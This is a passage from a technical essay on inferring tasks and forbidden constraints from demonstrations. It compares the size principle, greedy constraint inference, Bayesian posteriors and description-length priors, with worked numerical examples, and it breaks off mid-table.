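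Whether this gain is justified depends on how often the clause would hold by accident. If it would hold half the time, it has a 1 in 32 chance of holding in all five demonstrations, so if it does, that is fair evidence that somebody intended it. But when there are many candidate clauses, a few false ones can still hold in every demonstration. With five points to visit and no required order, there are 20 possible *before* clauses. If the agent picks an order at random each time, on average about 0.6 of these clauses hold in all of five demonstrations, and about 0.02 hold in all of ten.

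The extended version of the study includes a scenario of this kind. Shah and colleagues found that with ten or more demonstrations, the true formula was the most probable under both the chains prior and the trees prior. However, the other formulas in the posterior had more unneeded ordering clauses under the trees prior.

People's demonstrations are less helpful than random agents' because people have habits. At the dinner table, the fork went down before the spoon in 67 of 71 demonstrations (94%). If each demonstration independently has a 94% chance of following this order, ten in a row have a 56% chance of containing no exception. An observer who treated both orders as equally likely would, after ten such demonstrations, raise the odds of a fork-before-spoon rule by a factor of 1,024. The factor would be only about 1.8 if the observer knew how common the habit was among people with no such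 rule.

The most probable formula included this needless clause under the trees prior. Under the chains prior, the true formula was always among the five most probable.

It's less clear why the clause survived the four demonstrations that broke it. Shah and colleagues set the penalty so that one violation would cancel four satisfying demonstrations. If this applies to the fork clause alone, the four violations cancel 16 of its 67 doublings, and it still leads by a factor of $2^{51}$. But a demonstration that breaks one clause breaks the whole formula of 13. If each violation cancels the doublings from four demonstrations for all 13 clauses, the four violations cancel more than 200 doublings, and the fork clause should have lost. It could still have survived if the same four demonstrations also broke the true rule.

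The paper's main result is a similarity of over 90% between the inferred and true formulas, measured as the number of clauses they share divided by the number that appear in either. A formula with all 12 true clauses and the false one about the fork scores 12/13, or 92%, so the similarity could exceed 90% even if every inferred formula contained a false clause.

Shah and colleagues treat extra ordering clauses as fairly harmless because they over-constrain the task without causing incorrect behaviour. That is true when a robot sets the table itself, since putting the fork down first breaks no real rule, but not when it judges other people's work, which is the ability the researchers wanted to reproduce.

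### Inferring what is forbidden

A related line of work infers only prohibitions. In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Dexter Scobee and Shankar Sastry assume that the observer already knows what the demonstrator wants, such as a short route to a goal, and needs to learn only what is forbidden. A *constraint* forbids a state, an action or a feature of the environment. It resembles an always clause in the table-setting study, but its likelihood comes from a model of behaviour.

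The demonstrator is assumed to prefer traces with high reward but to choose somewhat randomly. In a deterministic world, a trace $\xi$ with reward $R(\xi)$ has this probability under a set of constraints $C$:

$$P(\xi \mid C) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{e^{R(\xi)}}{Z(C)} & \text{if } \xi \text{ breaks no constraint in } C \\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$Z(C)$ is the sum of $e^{R(\xi)}$ over all the permitted traces. Adding a constraint removes some traces from this sum, so $Z(C)$ falls and every remaining trace becomes more probable. If the new constraint removes a fraction $f$ of the probability, and none of the $n$ demonstrations breaks it, their likelihood rises by a factor of:

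$$\left(\frac{1}{1-f}\right)^n$$

For example, if 30% of people heading for the goal would normally cross a certain tile, and none of ten demonstrators does, forbidding the tile makes the demonstrations about 35 times as likely. This is the size principle, with size measured by expected behaviour instead of a count. Expected behaviour is a better measure than the number of clauses, because forbidding a tile that nobody would cross anyway adds almost nothing to the likelihood.

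The prior is uniform, so the likelihood alone determines which constraints are inferred. If any combination of constraints is allowed, the one with the highest likelihood forbids, in each state, every action that no demonstrator took there. This is slightly looser than a list of traces, since it still permits new routes made from demonstrated steps, but it also overfits, as Scobee and Sastry point out. They consider limiting the candidates to a library of plausible constraints, or penalising large sets. The penalty would discourage overfitting, but the number of combinations to check grows exponentially.

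They chose a *greedy* algorithm, which adds one constraint at a time:

1. Start with no constraints and predict how the demonstrator would behave.
2. For each state, action and feature, calculate the fraction of predicted traces that would include it at least once.
3. Among those that appear in no demonstration, forbid the one with the largest fraction.
4. Update the predictions and repeat, until the next constraint would improve them too little.

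After any number of steps, the chosen constraints remove at least 63% as much probability as the best possible set of the same size. This guarantee covers only how well the algorithm maximises the likelihood, not whether the constraints are real.

### When to stop adding constraints

The stopping rule is therefore the main protection against overfitting. Scobee and Sastry measure the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the demonstrated traces and the predicted ones, and stop adding constraints when the next one would reduce it by no more than a threshold, which they set to 0.1 in their main experiments. They chose this measure because the likelihood depends on the number of demonstrations.

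A constraint that removes a fraction $f$ of the probability reduces the divergence by $-\ln(1-f)$. With a threshold of 0.1, the algorithm therefore adds a constraint only if it removes more than about 9.5% of predicted behaviour, however many demonstrations there are.

With few demonstrations, this rule is too lenient. A harmless tile that 10% of people would cross just passes the threshold. There is a 35% chance that none of ten demonstrators crosses it, and the algorithm could then declare it forbidden on evidence of only 2.9 to 1. With many demonstrations, the rule can be too strict. If 5% of people would cross a tile and none of 100 demonstrators does, the evidence that it is forbidden is about 169 to 1, yet the tile can never pass the threshold.

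The experiments produced both missed and false constraints. On a nine-by-nine grid with 100 demonstrations, the algorithm found constraints of all three types but missed a forbidden diagonal move that pointed away from the goal. Agents would hardly ever have made that move even if it were allowed, so its absence from the demonstrations was unsurprising. False constraints were more common with fewer demonstrations and with lower thresholds. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the predictions matched the demonstrations closely even though many of the constraints were false, which is the usual sign of overfitting.

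The researchers also recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor, which they divided into one-foot squares. They learned the reward from people crossing the same space when it was empty. The algorithm detected the obstacle but forbade only some of its squares, along with three squares outside it. A lower threshold could have found the rest of the obstacle but might have added more false squares.

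The fixed reward can also produce false constraints. If people prefer to keep some distance from an obstacle, but the reward only measures how far they walk, the squares they avoid for comfort will look forbidden. Demonstrations without the obstacle can't reveal this preference. But a single careless step onto a forbidden square prevents the algorithm from ever learning that constraint, because it only learns constraints that every demonstration respects.

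### Later constraint inference

Several later methods kept the likelihood and extended it to harder settings. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) starts from the same formulation, including the uniform prior over sets of constraints. Stocking, McPherson and colleagues (2021), in *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference*, adapted it to continuous movement and tested it on simulated pendulums. They report that it can identify the most likely constraints even when demonstrations cover only a small part of the possible states. This suggests that the search can work, but the most likely constraints may not be the true ones, as the unrestricted case shows.

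McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, used maximum causal entropy to extend the method to worlds with chance events. They also allowed constraints that tolerate some risk, such as "don't take an action with more than a 25% chance of landing in this state". The likelihood never falls when the observer assumes a lower tolerance, provided the demonstrations still respect it. The method therefore sets the tolerance about as low as the demonstrations allow. Someone who would accept a 25% risk but never took more than a 10% risk will look as if 10% were their limit. This overfitting affects the risk tolerance within a constraint rather than the number of constraints.

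A test of the method used 100 simulated demonstrations on a grid where one move in ten went astray. The gains dropped off after the fourth constraint. The fifth was real, but the sixth was false and lay on the edge of the area the agent had visited. The method missed real constraints farther out. Its result therefore also depended on stopping at the right time.

A Bayesian observer can assign each constraint a probability instead of deciding at every step whether it is real. If one tile in 20 is forbidden, the harmless tile that 10% of people would cross and all ten demonstrators missed has a posterior probability of about 13% of being forbidden. The greedy algorithm could only forbid the tile or leave it out, whereas a robot with the posterior could avoid the tile when the detour is short and cross it when the detour is long.

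*Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (Papadimitriou and Brown, 2024) cites an earlier method that infers such a posterior. In the paper's own method, a person sorts demonstrations into groups from best to worst, and the algorithm samples a yes-or-no variable for each possible constraint and a penalty for breaking it. The likelihood depends only on how the demonstrations compare with each other. Adding a constraint on something that appears in none of them therefore doesn't raise the likelihood, so the size principle no longer favours forbidding unseen places. But the sampling step compares likelihoods without a prior that favours fewer constraints, so it gives no reason to reject such constraints either. The method also needs bad demonstrations.

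*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) describes a different way to forbid too much. It argues that when a demonstrator drives around a tree, constraint inference finds the tree together with all the states from which the driver could no longer avoid hitting it. As long as an episode lasts until the crash, "don't hit the tree" and "don't enter a state where hitting the tree is unavoidable" accept the same traces, so no demonstration in that car can distinguish them. The rules differ for a car with better brakes, which could safely enter some of the states that the second rule forbids.

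### Whether false constraints have become rarer

The greedy method still seems to produce false constraints when demonstrations are few. In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026; a different Shah from the one who studied table-setting) tried to infer constraints from people with different preferences. This ought to help, because people who want different things go to different places, and so show that more places are allowed. Their algorithm sorts the traces by preference while it adds constraints one at a time. On a six-by-six grid, ten traces came from an agent that liked grass and ten from one that liked rocks, and both had to avoid water. The algorithm correctly marked water as forbidden, but it also forbade several harmless tiles that neither agent had visited. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues say that limited coverage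 can lead it to "hallucinate" constraints.

Their stopping rule differs slightly from Scobee and Sastry's, although the paper describes the two as equivalent. As written, it requires a minimum increase in the total log likelihood, whereas the original uses the average per demonstration. Each constraint therefore needs the same amount of evidence however many demonstrations there are, as it would under a fixed prior penalty. This removes the arbitrary dependence on the number of demonstrations, but the researcher still has to choose the size of the penalty.

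Methods that use more information have better results. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) trains a neural network to represent the constraint, using only safe demonstrations. The method first learns how the world responds to actions near the demonstrated routes, then simulates nearby alternatives that would have earned a higher reward. A demonstrator who passed up a better option was probably prevented from taking it, so the method uses these alternatives as examples of forbidden behaviour. The method also checks that each demonstration would be close to the best available behaviour under the inferred constraint.

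This uses the demonstrator's choices more directly than asking which places they never visited. In simulated robot-control tasks, Zhang and colleagues report more accurate constraints and safer behaviour than with earlier methods that learn from fixed datasets, even though those methods also had access to potentially unsafe behaviour. But in the main experiments, the inference still relies on knowing the reward. If the reward leaves out something the demonstrator cares about, the method would treat an alternative they merely disliked as forbidden.

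*Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) instead aims to learn more from each demonstration by requesting those that would reduce uncertainty. In *Watch, Infer, Coordinate* (2026), a robot infers a partner's physical limits by watching it work with another agent. With two mobile robot arms, the share of constraints it got wrong fell from 19% after one demonstration to 0.9% after eight. In a similar setting with fixed arms, using both agents' behaviour rather than only the constrained agent's roughly halved the error.

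An error of 0.9% after eight demonstrations is far better than the greedy algorithm's results with small samples, but the comparison is loose because the robots and candidate constraints were different and the measure combines false constraints with missed ones. A fair test would run both methods on the same demonstrations and count false constraints separately, as Scobee and Sastry did when they varied the number of demonstrations on their grid.

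## How does a prior on description length restrain the likelihood?

Scobee and Sastry's greedy algorithm needs a hand-picked threshold to stop it adding constraints. A prior on description length similarly limits complexity for tasks of any kind. Every extra bit in a task's description lowers its prior probability, so a task with a longer description has to make the demonstrations more probable to compensate.

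### The shortest message

The *size prior* gives a task $T$ whose description takes $L(T)$ bits a probability proportional to $2^{-L(T)}$. Each extra bit halves the probability. The total over all tasks has to be finite, and Kraft's inequality guarantees this if no description is also the beginning of a longer one (telephone numbers have this property). Multiplying the prior by the likelihood, taking logarithms and changing the sign gives:

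$$-\log_2 P(T \mid D) = L(T) \;-\; \log_2 P(D \mid T) \;+\; \text{constant}$$

The most probable task is therefore the one that minimises the sum of the first two terms. The second term is also a length, because an efficient code uses about $-\log_2 P$ bits for an event of probability $P$. For example, identifying one of 64 equally likely traces takes six bits.

Someone could report the demonstrations to a colleague by first stating the task and then using it to say which of the accepted traces occurred. A vague task can be stated briefly but leaves a lot to say about each trace, and a memorised list of the demonstrations does the opposite. The principle of *minimum description length*, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, is to choose the task that makes the whole message shortest. With a size prior, this is the same as choosing the most probable task.

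Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia left the prior open when they defined the inference problem. The size prior is one possible choice.

### The small world, bit by bit

In the world of 256 traces, "reach the goal" takes 10 bits to write down, "reach the goal and avoid the puddle" takes 15, and a list of $k$ traces takes $10 + 8k$. Suppose the demonstrator never fails and picks at random from the accepted traces, and that all the demonstrations are dry and different from each other. The total message lengths are:

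| Distinct dry demonstrations | Reach the goal | Reach the goal and avoid the puddle | Exactly the traces shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 + 6 = 16 | 15 + 4 = 19 | 18 + 0 = 18 |
| 2 | 10 + 12 = 22 | 15 + 8 = 23 | 26 + 2 = 28 |
| 3 | 10 + 18 = 28 | 15 + 12 = 27 | 34 + 4.8 = 38.8 |
| 10 | 10 + 60 = 70 | 15 + 40 = 55 | 90 + 33.2 = 123.2 |

Each additional bit of difference doubles the odds. After one demonstration, "reach the goal" leads the list by 4 to 1 and the puddle task by 8 to 1. After two, it leads the puddle task by only 2 to 1. After three, the puddle task leads "reach the goal" by 2 to 1. By then, the list is about 3,500 times less probable than the puddle task, even though its likelihood is 152 times as high.

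The list never recovers as long as the demonstrations differ. Each new trace makes it 8 bits longer, whereas the puddle task needs only 4 bits to identify that trace. (A repeated trace adds nothing to the list, which changes the calculation.)

The prior applies the same rule to lists as to other descriptions. Each of the 256 lists of one trace is 18 bits long, and their combined prior probability equals that of "reach the goal", which is 10 bits long.

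The outcome depends on which candidates the observer considers. Suppose "do anything at all" is also a candidate and takes 5 bits. Its totals after one, two and three demonstrations are 13, 21 and 29 bits, so it leads after the first two demonstrations, and the puddle task leads after the third. "Reach the goal" never leads. With few demonstrations, a prior on description length tends to favour tasks that are too permissive.

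### When a condition pays for itself

Suppose a condition adds $c$ bits to a task, and a fraction $s$ of the task's accepted traces already satisfy it. Each demonstration that fits then takes $\log_2(1/s)$ fewer bits to encode. After $n$ such demonstrations, the longer task is more probable if:

$$n \log_2 \frac{1}{s} > c$$

The puddle condition adds 5 bits to the description, and a quarter of the traces that reach the goal satisfy it. Including it therefore raises the log-likelihood by 2 bits per demonstration, and the total gain exceeds 5 bits at the third demonstration. A five-bit condition that half the traces satisfy would need six demonstrations, and one that 90% satisfy would need 33. No number of demonstrations would justify adding "Don't leave the planet", because every trace satisfies it and the likelihood stays the same.

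A prior on description length helps exclude needless conditions, but only if the likelihood correctly measures how much each condition improves the fit to the demonstrations. A likelihood that counts clauses gives every satisfied clause one bit per demonstration, so a five-bit rule that the fork goes down before the spoon would outweigh its prior penalty after six demonstrations. If the observer knew that people follow this order 94% of the time anyway, the rule would need 57 demonstrations without an exception, and there is only about a 3% chance of seeing that many in a row. The prior can also favor adding conditions. Shah and colleagues gave each "always" or "eventually" clause a 0.8 probability of being included, which made the description 2 bits shorter with the clause than without it.

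A prior on description length penalizes each condition by the number of bits needed to name it, which allows for how many conditions could have fitted by luck. When an agent visits five points in random order, naming one of the 20 possible *before* clauses takes $\log_2 20$, or 4.3 bits, and on average $20/2^n$ of them hold by accident in all of $n$ demonstrations. If the likelihood credits a clause with one bit per demonstration, the gain exceeds the penalty once $2^n$ exceeds 20, which is exactly when the expected number of accidental clauses falls below one. The margin is small, though, because the gain also exceeds the penalty for any accidental clause that holds in all of five demonstrations.

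### A prior on length is not a prior on extension

One could also favour "small" tasks by giving each task a prior probability proportional to $1/|T|$, where $|T|$ is the number of traces it accepts. This has the same effect as one more successful demonstration, so it strengthens the likelihood's bias towards narrow tasks. After three demonstrations in the small world, it would raise the list's lead over the puddle task from 152:1 to about 809:1.

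A prior that favours tasks with smaller extensions is useful if the observer scores only whether the demonstrations fit. Every task that fits gets the same score, and this prior breaks the tie against "do anything at all". But the observer would then infer the task that only lists the demonstrations. With a prior on description length and the same score, the observer would instead infer the shortest task that fits, which is "do anything at all". Each prior corrects one kind of overfitting and makes the other more likely. The prior on description length works best with a likelihood that follows the size principle, since the likelihood then penalises tasks that accept too much and the prior penalises long descriptions.

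Some errors occur despite both penalties. In the toy-car example, one near miss made a slightly larger square 4.2 times as likely as the true one. If both squares take the same number of bits to describe, the prior on description length does not change this ratio.

A prior on description length may only barely favour a task that leaves out a mistake over one that memorises it. With nine dry demonstrations and one through the puddle, the list of all ten was about 43,000 times as likely as the puddle task when the observer set competence to the observed success rate. The list is 75 bits longer, and the prior's penalty for that length easily outweighs its advantage in likelihood. But the observer could instead keep the puddle task and add the one wet trace as an exception. This takes at least 8 more bits to state and improves the likelihood by about 7.7 bits, so the puddle task without the exception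 is favoured by only about 1.2 to 1.

### Measuring the length of an automaton

A real observer isn't given a handful of tasks with stipulated lengths to compare. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues designed Demonstration Informed Specification Search to search for a probable task among all deterministic finite automata. Such an automaton starts in a fixed state, and its current state and the next symbol, such as the colour of a tile, determine its next state. It accepts a sequence of symbols if it finishes in one of its *accepting states*.

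Vazquez-Chanlatte's dissertation gives an exact encoding. Let $b_Q$ be the number of bits needed to name a state and $b_\Sigma$ the number needed to name a symbol. Let $m$ be the number of transitions that lead to a different state, since the encoding leaves out the others. If $f$ is the number of accepting states or of non-accepting states, whichever is smaller, the length in bits is:

$$L = 3 + 2b_Q + 2b_\Sigma + (f+1)\,b_Q + m\,(b_\Sigma + 2b_Q)$$

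The last term usually dominates, because encoding each transition requires specifying two states and a symbol. The full rule on the coloured grid is to charge, avoid lava, and dry off before charging if wet. It needs four states (not yet charged, wet, charged and failed) and eight transitions. With four colours, its description length is 63 bits, or about 44 nats. The dissertation's figure for the true automaton is roughly 40 nats.

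### Searching with surprise

The search assigns each task an *energy*, which it tries to make as low as possible:

$$U(T) = h(T) + \theta\,L(T), \qquad h(T) = -\ln P(D \mid T)$$

The *surprise* $h(T)$ is the number of nats needed to encode the demonstrations given the task, and $\theta$ is the weight on the task's length. This is minimum description length with an adjustable relative weight on the two parts of the message.

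There are infinitely many automata, and one can't improve an automaton by nudging it slightly in a better direction, as one can with a numerical reward. The researchers' solution is to guess labels for traces that the demonstrator did *not* produce, and look for short automata that agree with the labels. The search repeats these steps:

1. Draw a short automaton that is consistent with the labels guessed so far.
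2. Use the maximum causal entropy model to predict how someone pursuing that task would behave.
3. Find a point where the demonstrator's choice is surprising, and sample a predicted trace that departs from the demonstration there.
4. Give this trace the opposite label to the one the automaton gives it, and add it to the collection.

For example, if the candidate task is only to reach a charger and avoid lava, the wet robot's detour to a drying tile is surprising. The search provisionally labels the direct route to a charger as unacceptable, so the next short automaton has to reject that route. Requiring the robot to dry off is one of the simplest ways to reject it.

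Some guesses will be wrong, so the search uses a form of *simulated annealing*. It always keeps a new candidate with lower energy and sometimes keeps one with higher energy, which lets it escape from early mistakes. It keeps higher-energy candidates less often as the run goes on. It also returns periodically to one of the best candidates so far, and in the dissertation's version it occasionally drops a label.

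Vazquez-Chanlatte warns that because automata are so flexible, a search that only reduced surprise could overfit the demonstrations and ignore the prior. Vazquez-Chanlatte's search therefore uses surprise to decide which traces to relabel, but compares candidates by their total energy.

### Two experiments on the grid

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues tested the search on the eight-by-eight grid with wind. In one experiment, they gave it two complete, unlabelled demonstrations. In one demonstration the agent went straight to a charger, and in the other it fell in the water and dried off first. Any automaton over the four colours was a candidate. In the second experiment, they gave the search only the unfinished demonstration with the detour, but limited the candidates to automata that already required charging and avoiding lava.

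The researchers compared the search with an enumeration of automata from the shortest upwards and with the same search using randomly chosen departure points.

| Method | Time with two complete demonstrations | Time with one unfinished demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise-guided search | 542 s | 353 s |
| Random departure points | 764 s | 464 s |
| Enumeration by length | 617 s | 820 s |

The researchers preferred to count iterations (automata sampled) because predicting behaviour for each new automaton took most of the time. With one unfinished demonstration, the guided search found a probable automaton in fewer than six iterations. For a revised version, the dissertation reports the median of five runs at each setting. With strong reliance on surprise, this version took between 10 and 30 iterations in the first experiment and typically one or two in the second, where enumeration took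 13.

In both experiments, the best automaton included the rule about drying off before charging. Recovering this rule from one unfinished demonstration is impressive, even with the other two rules given. But the best automata did not accept exactly the same traces as the true one after the robot had visited a certain kind of tile. The layout of the grid and the 15-step limit made the alternatives almost indistinguishable, and many had exactly the same energy.

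The experiments are better evidence about the search than about the prior. The researchers measured how quickly each method reached a low energy, but didn't run the search without the length term to see whether it would memorise the demonstrations. They also simplified the traces by removing white tiles and merging repeated colours, which made automata that count steps less likely.

### Description length depends on the language

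A rule that is short in one language may be long in another, so the same demonstrations can favour different tasks depending on the language. Vazquez-Chanlatte points out that non-deterministic automata, which can move to several states at once, are sometimes exponentially smaller than deterministic ones. For example, to accept strings of 0s and 1s whose tenth digit from the end is 1, a non-deterministic automaton needs 11 states and a deterministic one needs 1,024.

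Small choices of encoding have large effects. Naming a state takes two bits when there are four states and three bits when there are five, so adding a fifth state would lengthen the eight-transition automaton from 63 bits to 83, even if the automaton didn't use that state.

In an earlier draft of the search paper, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues measured length by counting transitions instead. Adding the drying rule to the other two raised the count from 3 to 6. With the dissertation's encoding, it raises the length from 33 bits to 63. If one unit of length weighs the same as one nat of surprise, then to offset the added length, the drying rule would have to make the demonstrations about 20 times as likely when length is counted in transitions, and about ten trillion times as likely when it is counted in bits.

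The standard reply is the *invariance theorem*, which Ray Solomonoff and Andrey Kolmogorov proved independently in the 1960s. Take two programming languages $A$ and $B$, each able to express any computation. There is a constant $c$ such that, for every object $x$:

$$L_A(x) \le L_B(x) + c$$

Here $L_A(x)$ is the length of the shortest program for $x$ in language $A$. Let $c$ be the length of an interpreter for $B$ written in $A$. Putting this interpreter in front of any program in $B$ gives a program in $A$ that is longer by $c$. Since $c$ doesn't depend on $x$, changing the language can shift the comparison between two tasks only by a limited amount, and enough demonstrations will overcome that shift.

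The theorem is less reassuring with few demonstrations. If the interpreter is 1,000 bits long in each direction, changing the language could shift the comparison between two tasks by up to 2,000 bits. The puddle condition saves 2 bits per demonstration, so offsetting that shift could take 1,000 more demonstrations. The theorem also doesn't cover restricted languages such as automata, where the gap can grow without limit, as the tenth-digit example shows.

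The observer also cannot avoid the problem by refusing to choose a language. Vazquez-Chanlatte notes that no uniform distribution exists over infinitely many tasks, so any prior has to favour some of them. He shows that a prior is equivalent to a preference for short descriptions if we define a task's length as minus the logarithm of its probability. Choosing a language therefore means choosing a prior, and the choice should reflect which tasks people set.

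The observer also has to choose the description language before seeing the demonstrations. Otherwise they could invent a one-bit name for the exact traces they had just seen, which would make the memorised list the simplest task. An observer who is unsure between two languages can give each half the prior probability. Each task's description is then at most one bit longer than it would be in the language that suits it better.

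### How strong the prior should be

A prior that is too strong can outweigh good evidence. In the small world, multiplying every description length by 10 would lengthen the puddle condition from 5 bits to 50. After 24 dry demonstrations, the observer would still prefer "reach the goal", even though the demonstrations are about 280 trillion times as likely under the puddle task.

If the prior is too weak, memorising becomes possible again. After three demonstrations, the list is 19 bits longer than the puddle task but encodes the demonstrations in 7.2 fewer bits, so it scores higher if the weight on length is below about 0.38.

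The paper's account of the search weights length and surprise equally, whereas the dissertation's multiplies length by 1/50. Vazquez-Chanlatte advises making $1/\theta$ larger than the length of a "large" task, so 50 means that he didn't expect the task to need much more than 50 nats. At that weight, the true automaton's 40 nats add only 0.8 to its energy, which would be offset if the demonstrations became 2.2 times as likely. In the small world, the same weight would put the list ahead of the puddle task by about 117 to 1.

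So the length term can't have kept the dissertation's automata short. The search itself probably did, because it considered automata with the fewest states first and drew each candidate from the first 20 that agreed with its labels. The weak prior also can't be normalized, because the number of automata grows with length faster than $e^{-L/50}$ shrinks, which makes the total over all automata infinite. An observer can still compare two automata, but can't say how probable either one is.

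Even a well-chosen prior loses influence as demonstrations accumulate. The puddle condition always adds 5 bits to the description, but it saves 2 bits with each demonstration. The prior's loss of influence is desirable if the likelihood is right, but if the likelihood is wrong, the prior only delays the error. When all of the toy car's misses landed just outside the square, the wider task gained about 0.14 nats per demonstration, so a five-bit penalty would hold it back for only about 24 demonstrations. The penalty on memorising, however, grows with the evidence, because the memorised list gets longer with every new trace.

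### The worth of a prior in demonstrations

One way to measure a prior's strength is to count the demonstrations it replaces. In the small world, the 5 bits against the puddle condition cancel the evidence from two and a half dry demonstrations. *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (Nguyen, Jiang and Kong, 2026) treats written task descriptions as priors and uses a similar measure. It defines a description's *effective sample size* as the number of extra demonstrations that a predictor without the description would need to match the error of one with it.

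Their tasks are lists of $d$ numbers rather than rules. Each demonstration gives noisy information about the numbers, and the description gives a guess at all of them. The guess's precision $c$ measures how close it is expected to be to the true numbers, on a scale where one demonstration adds about 1. If the guess is reliable and little else is known, it is worth about $c + d + 1$ demonstrations at the start and about $c$ after many. With five numbers and a precision of 100, it is worth 106 demonstrations before any arrive and 103 after 100 of them. A prior's influence can therefore fade while its worth in demonstrations hardly changes, because a hundred more demonstrations matter less when there are already thousands.

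If the same description has a 10% chance of being about the wrong task, it is worth only 4.7 demonstrations at the start, and making it more precise barely helps, because there is no evidence yet of whether it applies. After 100 demonstrations its worth rises to 83.5, because the demonstrations provide that evidence.

Nguyen and colleagues also trained neural networks on tasks where 10% of the descriptions were wrong. When every description in the test was right, the networks still discounted them and got only 60% of the available benefit. The researchers then gave large language models a guess at an average, a few sample numbers, and a warning that the guess had a 10% chance of being wrong. An ideal predictor gained the equivalent of 5.0 demonstrations from the guess, but only 0.3 if it never revised its trust in the guess. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 matched the ideal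 predictor when they reasoned before answering, and gained about 1 demonstration's worth when they didn't.

The figures don't apply to automata, but certainty is probably dangerous there too. An observer who might have chosen the wrong language should give other languages some probability, so that demonstrations can correct the choice.

### Simple tasks and true tasks

People sometimes set complicated tasks, so the shortest explanation may be wrong. Suppose the demonstrator in the small world accepts 16 traces that all reach the goal but follow no other pattern. The true task is then a list that takes 138 bits to describe. "Reach the goal" takes only 10 bits, but it needs 2 more bits than the list for each demonstration. The true task therefore becomes more probable only after more than 64 demonstrations, so the prior delays the correct inference but doesn't prevent it.

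Short descriptions can also be favored without assuming that the true task is simple. If no description is the beginning of another, at most $2^{15}$, or 32,768, tasks can have descriptions of 15 bits or fewer. Any of these tasks that would reject at least 20% of the demonstrator's traces has at most a $0.8^{68}$ chance of fitting 68 independent demonstrations. Even if all 32,768 tasks were this bad, the chance that any of them would fit is below 1%. A task with a short description that fits many demonstrations is therefore unlikely to reject much of what the demonstrator does, however complicated the true task is. This argument doesn't extend to long descriptions, because there are so many of them that some will fit by accident.

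But the argument covers only one kind of overfitting. The task "do anything at all" is short and accepts every trace, so only the likelihood can count against it. Sometimes the likelihood can't separate a task from a shorter, more permissive one. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues give the example of a task that requires the agent to avoid a certain kind of tile when the workspace has none. The demonstrations are equally likely with or without that rule, so the size prior favours the shorter task, and the observer would infer that the agent is free to step on those tiles.

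## What changes when demonstrations are chosen, repeated or rejected?

The size principle multiplies one likelihood for each demonstration, which is correct only if the demonstrations are independent draws. But people repeat themselves, and they pick demonstrations to make a point. The number of demonstrations is then no longer a good measure of how much evidence the observer has, and a size prior doesn't always correct the error.

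### One trace shown twice

In the small world of 256 traces, suppose the demonstrator takes one dry route to the goal and then takes exactly the same route again. The task "exactly the trace shown" takes 18 bits to write down. If the observer counts every showing as an independent draw, the total message lengths are:

| Times the same dry trace appears | Reach the goal | Reach the goal and avoid the puddle | Exactly the trace shown |
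|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 + 6 = 16 | 15 + 4 = 19 | 18 + 0 = 18 |
| 2 | 10 + 12 = 22 | 15 + 8 = 23 | 18 + 0 = 18 |
| 3 | 10 + 18 = 28 | 15 + 12 = 27 | 18 + 0 = 18 |
| 10 | 10 + 60 = 70 | 15 + 40 = 55 | 18 + 0 = 18 |

After the second showing, the memorised trace leads "reach the goal" by 4 bits, or 16 to 1. After the third, it leads the puddle task by 512 to 1. The size prior prevented memorising when the demonstrations were all different, because each new trace made the list 8 bits longer. A repeated trace doesn't lengthen the list, so the penalty from the prior stays the same.

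This conclusion assumes that the demonstrator chooses afresh each time. Someone picking at random from 64 routes has a 1 in 64 chance of repeating the previous one, so a repeat would be a suspicious coincidence. But most people who have found a route that works will use it again, even if the task allows others.

Suppose the demonstrator repeats the previous trace with probability $r$ and otherwise picks again at random. The probability of seeing the same trace again is then:

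$$r + \frac{1-r}{|T|}$$

If $r$ is 50%, a repeat is about 51% likely under "reach the goal" and 100% likely under the one-trace task. After two identical demonstrations, "reach the goal" is still about twice as probable as the one-trace task. It remains more probable as long as $r$ is above about 24%.

An observer who fixes $r$ at one half still ends up memorising, but more slowly, with the one-trace task taking the lead at the fourth identical demonstration. Being uncertain about $r$ too is safer. If every value of $r$ is equally plausible beforehand, ten identical demonstrations put the one-trace task ahead by only about 2.5 to 1, compared with about 4,500 trillion to 1 if the observer treats them as independent. A small lead seems reasonable, since someone who does exactly the same thing ten times might be performing a ritual.

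Demonstrations can also depend on each other without being identical. The table-setting demonstrations that Shah and colleagues collected came from only six people. If each person sets the table by habit, the demonstrations contain at most six independent observations about the needless fork-and-spoon rule. Those observations justify at most six doublings, a factor of 64, rather than the 67 that counting clauses gives.

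### Counting dependent demonstrations as fewer

The simplest remedy is to count each distinct trace once. This is too crude when repeats carry some information or when different traces come from the same habit. *Sampling assumptions in inductive generalization* (Navarro, Dry and Lee, 2012) proposed a compromise between strong and weak sampling.

Navarro and colleagues give the example of a person learning how strong beer is. The first four beers are two Victoria Bitters, a Tooheys New and a Coopers Pale Ale, all with between 4.5% and 4.6% alcohol. A learner who treated these as four random draws from all beers would have strong evidence that every beer is between 4% and 5%. But the second Victoria Bitter adds no new information, and the others are Australian beers that similar bars tend to serve. Navarro and colleagues suggest that perhaps only one or two of the four should count as strongly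 sampled, in which case a Belgian beer with 8.5% would not be very surprising.

In their model, each observation has a probability $\theta$ of being strongly sampled, and is otherwise weakly sampled. For a trace that task $T$ accepts, in a world with $N$ possible traces, the likelihood is:

$$P(\xi \mid T, \theta) = (1-\theta)\,\frac{1}{N} + \theta\,\frac{1}{|T|}$$

Setting $\theta$ to 1 gives strong sampling and setting it to 0 gives weak sampling. Navarro and colleagues interpret values in between as describing a learner who has seen $n$ observations but thinks only $\theta n$ of them are genuine new samples.

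The formula and this interpretation can give quite different answers. In the small world, each dry demonstration favours the puddle task over "reach the goal" by these factors:

| $\theta$ | Mixed-sampling formula | Counting only a fraction $\theta$ of the demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
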